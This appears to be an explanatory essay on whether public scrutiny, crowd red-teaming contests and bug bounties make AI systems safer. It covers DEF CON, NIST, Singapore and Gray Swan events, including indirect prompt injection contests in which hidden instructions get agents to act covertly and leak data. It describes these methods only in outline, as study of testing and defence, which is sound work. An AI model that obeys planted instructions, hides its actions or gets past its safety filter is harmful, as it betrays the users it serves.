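# When Public and Crowd Scrutiny Makes AI Systems Safer

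## What public scrutiny of AI is and how it could make a system safer

Public scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI system, or the rules for it, by people and organizations other than its developer and any body formally appointed to check it. They include chatbot users, hobbyists, journalists, academics, charities, and residents whose city uses software to help decide who gets a benefit. Some spend months on a single system. Others belong to a crowd, in which many people each contribute a small test, rating, report or comment, usually without knowing one another.

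Developers test their own systems, and companies and governments hire professionals to audit them. The public also scrutinizes these systems, often uninvited, and much of that scrutiny produces no change. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only a subset led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban. The sample extends beyond the public to regulators and hired firms, but it gives little reason to assume that examining a system improves it.

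### Four forms of scrutiny

People who look for faults in an AI system mainly use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave. It ranges from a single researcher's work to public contests with many entrants. Testers record what they find in a flaw report, a documented claim, with evidence, that the system behaves outside its stated design and limits. Some companies pay a bounty for valid reports.

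People who judge a model's behaviour give an opinion and don't have to show that anything is broken. A user clicks a thumbs-up or picks the better of two answers, and the developer can use the totals to adjust the model. The totals can mislead if people reward answers that please them.

People report harm after it has happened, through complaints, news stories or lawsuits. They may never have used the system. A tenant rejected by screening software, for example, is not its customer but belongs to an affected group, which means the people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it.

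Members of the public can take part in rule-making by commenting on a draft law, sitting on a citizens' panel or helping to write the principles a model should follow. For this to make a system safer, someone must also apply the resulting rules.

The forms of scrutiny overlap in practice. For example, a family that sues over a harm may later give evidence for a bill. It still helps to distinguish them because being right means something different in each. Other people can check a flaw report by trying to reproduce it. A rating is good evidence of what the rater liked but much weaker evidence of what was true or safe. A dispute over a rule may depend on values that no test can settle.

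### From looking to fixing

For scrutiny to make a system safer, a whole series of things has to go right:

1. **Access.** Someone outside can use the system, or see its effects, well enough to examine it.
2. **Detection.** That person notices the problem.
3. **Report.** The problem reaches someone who can act on it, with enough evidence to be usable.
4. **Triage.** The recipient sorts incoming reports to decide which are real, new and urgent.
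5. **Decision.** Someone with power over the system, or over its rules, chooses to act.
6. **Fix.** Engineers, managers or lawmakers make a change that addresses the problem.
7. **Check of the fix.** Someone tests whether the change worked.

Software security has a similar chain. CERT/CC, a centre that handles reports of software flaws, describes it in the guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The phases run from discovery through reporting, validation and repair to public notice and installation of the repair, and the person who reported the flaw is responsible for confirming the fix. The guide has no separate step for deciding whether to fix the flaw, which matters little in security because most vendors agree that a hole needs closing. AI developers and their critics often disagree about whether a behaviour is a fault at all, so the chain for AI should have a separate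 decision step.

If any of the seven steps fails, scrutiny doesn't make the system safer, and even small chances of failure compound. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a problem makes it through all seven 48% of the time. If the decision step succeeds only 10% of the time because the company has no reason to act, that figure drops to about 5%. Perfect detection would raise it only to about 6%, so adding testers can't make up for a company that has no reason to act.

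*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined a case in which improvements followed public scrutiny. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, measured how often commercial face-analysis software got a person's gender wrong and published the error rates with the makers' names. Within seven months, all three named companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, released new versions. On a re-test, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. The gap between the named companies and these two suggests that public naming contributed to the improvements, but doesn't prove it, because the first audit had no figures for Amazon or Kairos and a company may have several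 reasons to update a product.

### What numbers can and cannot do

The argument for crowds begins with a short formula. Suppose a system has a fault, and each of n independent testers finds it with probability p. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault is so obscure that a given tester has a 1% chance of finding it, an in-house team of 20 would find it about 18% of the time. A group of 500 testers, no more skilled than the staff, would find it about 99% of the time.

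The result changes if the fault appears only in one language that 5 of the 500 testers speak. Only those five can find it, and even if each has a generous 10% chance, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Recruiting 39 more speakers would raise it to 99%, while recruiting 5,000 people who don't speak the language would leave it unchanged. The chance depends on how many testers could see the fault, which the total headcount doesn't show. Copying has a similar effect, since 500 people who all try the same ten tricks from one web page are closer to ten testers than to 500.

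Evidence from ordinary software broadly supports the idea that different people find different problems. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 programmes that pay outsiders for security flaws. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, which Maillart and colleagues attribute to each person having a particular set of skills and exhausting it. They recommend recruiting newcomers over trying to keep the best performers. Attention also fades, and on their fitted curve the rate of finds in the tenth week of a typical programme was roughly 40% of the rate in the first. These are correlations, and a programme with more flaws to find may attract more researchers.

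Ratings need a different calculation because the developer acts on the total rather than on any single vote. The classic result is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the rest. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance falls toward 0. For an odd number n of voters, the chance of a correct majority is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 0.1% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

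The weakest assumption is that voters judge independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even voters who never speak to one another share evidence, language and ways of thinking, and these common causes lead them to err together. Suppose that on 80% of questions the shared evidence is good and each voter is right 60% of the time, while on the other 20% it misleads and each is right 40% of the time. One voter is then right 56% of the time overall. The majority of a very large crowd is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many voters are added.

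A crowd is less reliable when its members copy an opinion leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter does this with a fixed probability. As the crowd grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a voter judging independently is right. If p is 55%, the limit is about 9%. So if one in ten such raters copies a popular commentator, a large enough crowd will be wrong whenever the commentator is.

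The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. Whether a chatbot should joke about religion may have no correct answer. In that case, a majority vote shows the developer only what most raters prefer, which is still useful to know.

### Who should do the looking

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Outsider Oversight* that outsiders notice problems that insiders miss. Internal reviewers tend to put regulators and customers first. The customer for a predictive policing tool, for example, is the police department, not the residents whom officers stop when using it. Employers can also suppress internal warnings, as Facebook reportedly did when its own researchers raised concerns about bias and misinformation. Official testers miss problems too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly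 tested face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, after the Gender Shades study, it found that the software could misidentify Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as those of white men.

A separate argument is that people affected by AI have a right to a say in decisions about it, whether or not their involvement improves the result. Ter-Minassian (2025) argues in *Democratizing AI Governance* that everyone has a stake in these decisions because AI affects health care, jobs and justice, yet a few companies and policymakers now make them. Because this argument does not depend on the public finding faults, it does not show that public involvement makes systems safer.

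Others would leave the work to experts with deep access, meaning people who can examine a model's internals, its training records or the staff who built it. Ter-Minassian also presents the arguments for this view, which are that scientific questions are settled by evidence rather than by vote, that public debate about AI swings between panic and hype, and that deliberation is slow. The main example, the authority of epidemiologists during the COVID-19 lockdowns, is an analogy and doesn't measure one way of checking an AI system against another. The argument about access is more concrete. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that testers cannot compute some standard accuracy measures through interfaces that withhold a model's probability scores. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields, from finance to health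 care, had some route to confidential information, while outside critics of AI struggle to get any. They take this as a reason to let more outsiders in. That conclusion seems sound, though access is easier to arrange for a few dozen vetted specialists than for a crowd.

This debate goes back to at least the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to judge policy. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who never hear what the public needs will end up governing for the few.

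Publishing a flaw can also do harm, because anyone who reads a method for getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot can use it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can help attackers when the people running the software have no way to fix it. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the public hears once a remedy exists. François and colleagues quote a 2024 judgement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that openly published security tools help defenders more than attackers, but that judgement does not cover unrepaired flaws. CPO Magazine has since reported that organisations are preparing for attackers who use AI to find flaws at "machine speed", which would leave makers less time between a leak and an attack. The danger varies with the fault. Publishing a face classifier's error rates, for example, gives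 an attacker very little.

### Power, and the appearance of it

The most persistent complaint about public involvement is that consultation without power changes nothing. The standard text on this complaint, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), comes from American city planning. Arnstein drew on experience advising Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens actually hold.

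| Band | Rung | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme |
| | 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the decision-making seats |
| | 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate and trade concessions with officials |
| Tokenism | 5. Placation | Citizens advise, and officials keep the right to decide |
| | 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing |
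| | 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens about the plan |
| Non-participation | 2. Therapy | Officials try to "cure" the citizens |
| | 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens on powerless committees to win support |

Arnstein called participation without a transfer of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". At one meeting in New Haven, officials counted hands for and against a health clinic, then cited the meeting as proof that residents had taken part in planning.

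Yet the same article contains a counterexample. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to be better shoppers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation changed the plan because the officials were willing to listen, so the complaint is defensible only as a claim that consultation doesn't guarantee change. Arnstein also conceded that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a unified group. The ladder has a further limit for AI because it ranks participation by how much power people have, and a group with full control of a system can still choose a dangerous one.

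Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, applied the complaint to AI and called the practice participation-washing, which means consulting people to look accountable while leaving the decision unchanged. They distinguish participation as work, such as the unpaid labelling people do when they solve a website's picture puzzle; participation as consultation, such as a one-off workshop; and participation as justice, a lasting partnership on fair terms. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) links this scheme to Arnstein's ladder. On this view, users who click a thumbs-up are working for the developer but get no say in what the developer does with their feedback.

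Companies can also use their critics' reputations to look credible. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition firm that advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union while it faced legal action over how it had gathered its photographs. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls it audit-washing when companies do this with audits.

Motives are hard to prove, so it is better to judge public participation by its outcome than by its sincerity. The French climate convention of 2019 brought together 150 citizens chosen by lot, who produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass these on "without a filter". Ter-Minassian recounts that most did not become policy in their original form, although a 2021 law drew on them. It would be too harsh to call the convention a sham, but it did not give citizens the power to decide policy.

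### What counts as effective

Showing that scrutiny made an AI system safer requires two kinds of evidence. The first is a documented change in a system or rule, such as a new version, a withdrawn feature or a clause in a statute, with some record connecting the change to the people who pressed for it. The second is evidence that harm fell, such as an independent re-test, injury or error counts from before and after the change, or a comparison with a similar system that was not scrutinized.

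The second requirement is much harder to meet. Complaints may drop because people have given up complaining. A city may scrap a biased algorithm and return to officials who were no fairer. Gender Shades meets the first requirement and comes nearer to the second than most audits do, because Raji and Buolamwini went back and measured error again. But they measured it on a fixed set of politicians' portraits, so their figures don't show whether fewer people suffered from a wrong match at a border or in a police station.

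## Public testing events: DEF CON, NIST and Singapore

In August 2023, attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could join a contest to make chatbots misbehave. AI Village, which runs AI events at the convention, organized it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that arranges outside tests of AI. The White House backed the contest. In Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers counted 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the companies had been struggling on their own to test on a large scale or with a diverse group of people.

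Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. According to ITPro Today, judges accepted 76% of the submissions meant to show faulty maths, 61% of those on false geography and 45% of those on false legal information. More than half of the submissions succeeded in the challenges to extract a hidden credit card number or gain control of a made-up company's network. Submissions succeeded less often when participants tried to make the chatbots excuse human rights abuses such as forced child labour (20%) or rank one group of people below another (24%). One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. The percentages cover only the attempts people chose to submit, so they indicate which faults were easier to produce but don't measure how often a chatbot gets maths wrong in normal use.

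The chatbots also tended to accept a false claim in a question and build on it, a fault that ordinary users can run into by accident. One participant's question wrongly described Qatar as the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot replied with details of the country's iron reserves. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

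Little is known about what the companies fixed. According to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organizers released the conversations without saying which company's model produced which answer. An outsider therefore can't match a fault to a company or check whether a later version still has it. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole products with extra layers of protection. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organizers shared the results with the White House science office and a group of members of Congress interested in AI.

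### Single failures and systematic flaws

The 2024 contest at DEF CON tested a single model, OLMo, and its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was present. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, several of whom judged the entries, describe the event in *To Err is AI* (2024). Over two days, 495 people filed 200 flaw reports, and the judges paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

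Entrants had to test a document as well as a chatbot. OLMo came with a model card, a developer's public description of what a model is for and how well it performs. The organizers had made its claims deliberately too ambitious, then teased the audience that nobody would find anything wrong. They judged each report on three criteria:

- **Significance:** whether the problem matters.
- **Evidence:** whether the data support the claim.
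- **Consistency:** whether the behaviour conflicts with the model card.

The third criterion is needed because language models always make some mistakes. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the true figure is exactly 95% and a tester asks 20 such questions, with independent answers, the tester has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, so a single bad answer is no evidence against the card. The chance of five or more failures is only about 0.3%, so that many would be good evidence that the claim is wrong. A flaw is systematic if it occurs more often, or across a wider range of uses, than the developer has told people to expect.

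This calculation assumes that the 20 questions are typical of the kind the card describes, but hackers pick questions they expect to work. The organizers partly addressed this by logging every prompt and answer, so that nobody could submit the failures and leave out the successes. Deciding what matters was harder. In an account published by CSET, a prizewinner asked whether the developer should change the card if the model refused only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people.

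McGregor and colleagues also wanted reports of faults that involve no attacker. They cited two cases in which lawyers filed court papers containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered, but the security industry's word "vulnerability" fits badly because nobody had broken into anything.

### What the judges did with 200 reports

Reviewing a flaw report properly is like refereeing a short scientific paper. The judges didn't have time to review 200 reports this way, so they gave full reviews only to those that passed quick initial checks. They returned most reports at the first stage because they considered the problem insignificant. Typically, an entrant had shown one example of a weakness that the developer already knew about, without showing that it was systematic. Judges and volunteers then coached entrants through revisions, and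 McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without this personal help.

Many of the hackers were used to a field in which one working break-in is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. To keep them interested, the judges introduced two bounties during the first day, $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic flaw. Entrants could mass-produce ways past the safety filter and claim $50 for each, and the judges soon received so many that they stopped paying the small bounty for them at the end of the day. Standing bounty programmes face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because people will submit whatever earns a bounty.

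McGregor and colleagues don't regret offering the small $50 bounty, mainly because of a participant they call the "security engineer". He first submitted single failures of the filter and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. The $50 bounty kept him going, though he was annoyed again when it was narrowed. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to show that the filter failed systematically, which won him two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of the money paid out at an event with 495 participants.

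The "policy researcher", who wrote the account CSET published, also earned a first bounty by getting past the filter. A talk with an organizer on the second day led the researcher to look for gaps in the model card instead. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses and didn't mention legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, got some of it wrong and described laws that don't exist. The researcher filed a report with eight test questions, added 12 more after the judges said it needed 20, and won the prize for best single submission. The developer added a warning to the card that the model is no substitute for a qualified professional.

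The engineer's findings matter mainly if someone sets out to misuse the model, while the researcher's finding applies to anyone who asks an innocent legal question. Discovering it took knowledge of how people get hurt more than skill at breaking software. But the flaw was partly a product of the contest, because participants hadn't seen other documentation in which the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice. The "fix" copied that warning into a second document.

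The reports also led the judges to a fault in the event's set-up. When OLMo's safety filter, a separate model called WildGuard, detected a harmful request, it passed the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. The judges had expected something stricter. OLMo could still answer, so a fixed refusal would have been safer. Participants couldn't see how the filter was set up, but many of their reports reflected it. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers document the safety of the whole system, because a small change in how its parts fit together can undo the protection each part offers.

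Far more of the process from testing to fixing is visible than in 2023. Staff from the developer's safety programme read the reports and changed the model card within two days, but they did not change the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning about legal advice "substantially reduces" the chance that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they offer no measurement, and a warning helps only people who read it. They also expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. Confirming that would require a re-test like the one that followed Gender Shades.

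### NIST opens the test to any adult resident

Participants at DEF CON had to attend a hacker convention, but in September and October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise open to any US resident aged 18 or over. It was part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models in everyday roles, trying to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and plot spoilers from a film and television guide. Spoilers are harmless, but they are a convenient stand-in for information that a system should withhold.

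The organizers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Two teams tested office software that four developers had volunteered. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing, which made this one of the few events where participants examined the official framework as well as the products.

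Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises work and that other countries can copy them. But for the two American exercises, they don't say how many faults testers found, and they don't name the products or any repairs. The exercises show that a government body can recruit several hundred volunteers and find capable testers among them, but not that any system became safer.

### Singapore tests in nine countries

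During the 2024 contest at DEF CON, the organizers began requiring entries in English because the judges had trouble grading those in Japanese and Korean. A few months later, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Humane Intelligence held an event to look for faults that English-only testing would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest in Singapore in November 2024 for 54 people from nine countries, followed by an online round in December for 308 people from seven countries. Most of the in-person participants were experts in culture and language, not in AI. They tested four models under codenames: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for South-East Asian languages.

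The subject was cultural bias. In workshops beforehand, the experts discussed which prejudices mattered in their own countries and voted on priorities. Indian participants put caste first, while South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants raised age bias against young people. IMDA then asked everyone to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers.

Participants at the in-person contest flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In the online round, participants flagged 3,104 responses and annotators accepted 1,887. In the in-person contest, 86.1% of the accepted cases needed only one message from the user. Annotators accepted a higher share of flagged responses in regional languages than in English for every type of bias.

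| Type of bias | Accepted, English | Accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class or wealth | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All types | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. It calls the figures indicative, because they depend partly on how well participants wrote in each language and how widespread a given prejudice is. Some of the 18-point gap may also come from different marking standards, since IMDA's staff and associates scored the English answers while annotators from each country scored the regional ones. Like the DEF CON percentages, these figures are shares of what participants flagged, not of everything the models wrote.

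The individual examples make a stronger case for local testers. In an English conversation, a model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognize three stereotypes that a reader in California might miss. In Malay, a model stated that women between 20 and 40 fall for online scams especially easily. In Thai, a model accepted an insulting reading of an idiom about older women, though people often use the idiom to describe someone with experience.

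Some accepted cases are debatable. A Vietnamese user wrote that her director had passed her over because she was a woman, and asked why people think that way. The model listed possible reasons, including that some people are prejudiced against women as leaders. The tester flagged this as justifying the prejudice, though it could equally be read as explaining it. IMDA's guide for annotators covered borderline cases, but no guide can remove such disagreements.

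IMDA planned to turn the results into benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that a developer can run on any model. Its scoring therefore gave more points for bias that appeared after a single message, because single questions are easier to reuse. In 2025, Kennedy and colleagues described the Singaporean government as "actively pursuing" the work. A benchmark would let later models benefit from the effort of a few hundred people, if developers choose to run it and act on the result.

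### Security theatre and the choice of questions

The organizers of all these events argue that developers who test behind closed doors set their own standards and check their own work. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped run the exercises, add that a public event can draw on the variety of a whole country and help small firms that have no red team. The Singapore event offers the best evidence for the claim about variety. The claim about small firms is still unproven, because the CAMLIS results don't show what the four developers gained.

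Feffer, Sinha and colleagues are more sceptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six cases of red teaming, of which the 2023 DEF CON event was the only public contest. They argue that presenting the practice as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a show of protection that leaves people no safer. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to hold back a model. Developers often kept the details of their fixes private, which made it hard to tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Crowds also had only about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to look for faults that were quick to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

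The point about release is weaker for DEF CON than for a company's internal tests, because the contestants had no say in whether a model went on sale. The point about easy faults is well supported. Even in 2024, when a better finding could earn $500, most entrants went after the safety filter, and the judges had to withdraw a bounty to discourage them. Even so, Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming revealed harmful behaviour in every case they studied, and that more systematic tests seemed to have missed it. They also note that none of the six had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and more time and resources. Singapore's 12-day online round came a little closer to that, although IMDA still fixed the topic and limited each attempt to three messages.

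Another criticism concerns who decides what to test. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They found that these events let the public examine systems that companies had already built, but not help shape systems still in development. The choice of what counts as bad behaviour matters just as much. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

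Singapore partly answered this by letting participants rank the biases and asking them to behave like normal users, but IMDA still chose bias as the subject and arranged which models to test. Singh and colleagues describe other events that started from a community's or profession's own concerns. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, SeedAI and a local group called Black Tech Street combined red teaming with trying out uses of AI in areas of Black life. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined other experts to compare five models' answers to questions about elections. Singh and colleagues also value public events because people learn how AI systems fail by testing them. That benefit doesn't depend on a company fixing anything, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the systems improved.

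### Public testing in 2025 and 2026

Singapore has continued its programme with a narrower group of testers. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) covers a second challenge, held in January 2026, for which institutes in 14 countries each nominated five people. More than 80 testers took part, with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. The focus moved from bias in models to leaks of private data from applications. IMDA staff told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026) that citizens most often encounter AI through applications. The testers worked on seven simulated applications, each in English and a regional language, and every tester got at least one to leak private data in both languages.

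GovInsider reported that the applications were far more secure in English, but IMDA's figures are more mixed. In three of IMDA's four categories of attempts, the regional-language versions leaked more often, by about 1 to 31 percentage points. In the fourth, the English versions leaked more often, at 38% against 26%. Attempts that worked in Vietnamese also didn't produce comparable results in Malay, so a developer can't test one regional language and assume that the others behave the same way. The same request leaked data only some of the time, which is another reason to test repeatedly before calling a failure systematic.

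Singapore also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where organizations can submit their AI applications for testing. According to GovInsider, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank entered a chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named particular shares in a way a reader could take as investment advice. Testing is arranged with the application's owner rather than done by the public, but the results go directly to an organization that can change the product.

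IMDA said in early 2025 that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was considering a similar exercise on cultural bias in more of the country's languages. Companies also run prize contests and standing bounties, which let outsiders report faults without waiting for an event.

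## Prize contests, bug bounties and the flood of machine-written reports

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a website where people compete for money by trying to make AI models break their rules. The site opened in September 2024 with a contest that had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2024). AI developers and government institutes have sponsored later contests.

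*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in spring 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute sponsored with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The targets were AI agents, systems that can take actions such as looking up a record or sending an email. Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, each giving an agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. The models appeared under false names. New scenarios came out each week for a month, and the $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. An AI judge quickly assessed each submission, and participants could appeal to experts from the UK institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

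Human judges could never have read that many. Judges at DEF CON in 2024 struggled with 200 flaw reports, largely because they had to decide whether each problem mattered. The Arena's organizers decide that when they write each scenario, so software only has to check whether the forbidden thing happened. The drawback is that participants mostly find new ways to cause failures the organizers have already thought of.

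### 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent

In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a contest on indirect prompt injection. In this type of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it while working for a user obeys them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks, attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

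Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 3.2% average is not the chance that an ordinary agent gets hijacked, because it depends on which models and scenarios participants chose to attack. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would, and the organizers had asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance.

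Real attackers can try again, though. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the odds of at least one success would be slightly better than even after 139 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. But this average is a poor guide to the risk in any one task. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in the main rounds, and none succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If those attempts had been spread evenly, each with the same 0.5% chance, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. Either some scenarios were much easier to break than others or participants concentrated on a few of them.

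Willison (2026) described a smaller challenge with a very different result, in which members of the public emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, whereas a 0.5% success rate would have produced about 30 leaks. The test covered a single assistant with explicit instructions not to act on anything in an email, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. But it does suggest that a newer model with a narrow job can be much harder to hijack than the contest average implies.

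The 2026 results name every model, unlike those of the 2023 DEF CON contest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that such comparisons can help users choose a model for agent work. The ranking warrants some caution, however. Several developers whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Anthropic, whose models had some of the lowest rates, proposed the contest. Gray Swan sells testing and protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The false names at least kept participants from going easy on a favourite or singling out a rival.

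### What the sponsors did with the results

Each participating developer received the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), developers can use these attacks to train defences, while Gray Swan withholds the rest to keep later tests fair. The UK institute and CAISI received all the data, which CAISI plans to use to improve its own security measurements and advise on the design of future contests.

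The saved attacks can also be reused to re-test models. Gray Swan ran a sample of 2,679 of them against the original models and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the difference may arise because participants had tuned certain attacks to the older model, and Dziemian and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to the contest. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

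OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a sponsor using the contest. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. To test it, OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because contest participants had 13 models to choose from and GPT-5.1 was added only for the last round.

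OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best released model from four months earlier. OpenAI also checked that the new model hadn't become safer just by refusing more requests. Few cases of public scrutiny include both a documented change and a measured improvement after it. But the attacks used in training came from a machine, and the contest's visible contribution was a set of scenarios and a human score to beat.

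Outsiders still have trouble comparing developers' progress. VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that Anthropic was publishing results on the benchmark built from the spring 2025 contest, while OpenAI was relying on an internal evaluation. When a developer picks its own test, it can report improvement every time, but no one can use those results to rank it against a competitor.

### A small group does most of the work

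Participation in Gray Swan's contests has gone up and down with the prize money.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | $40,000 |
| Spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 |
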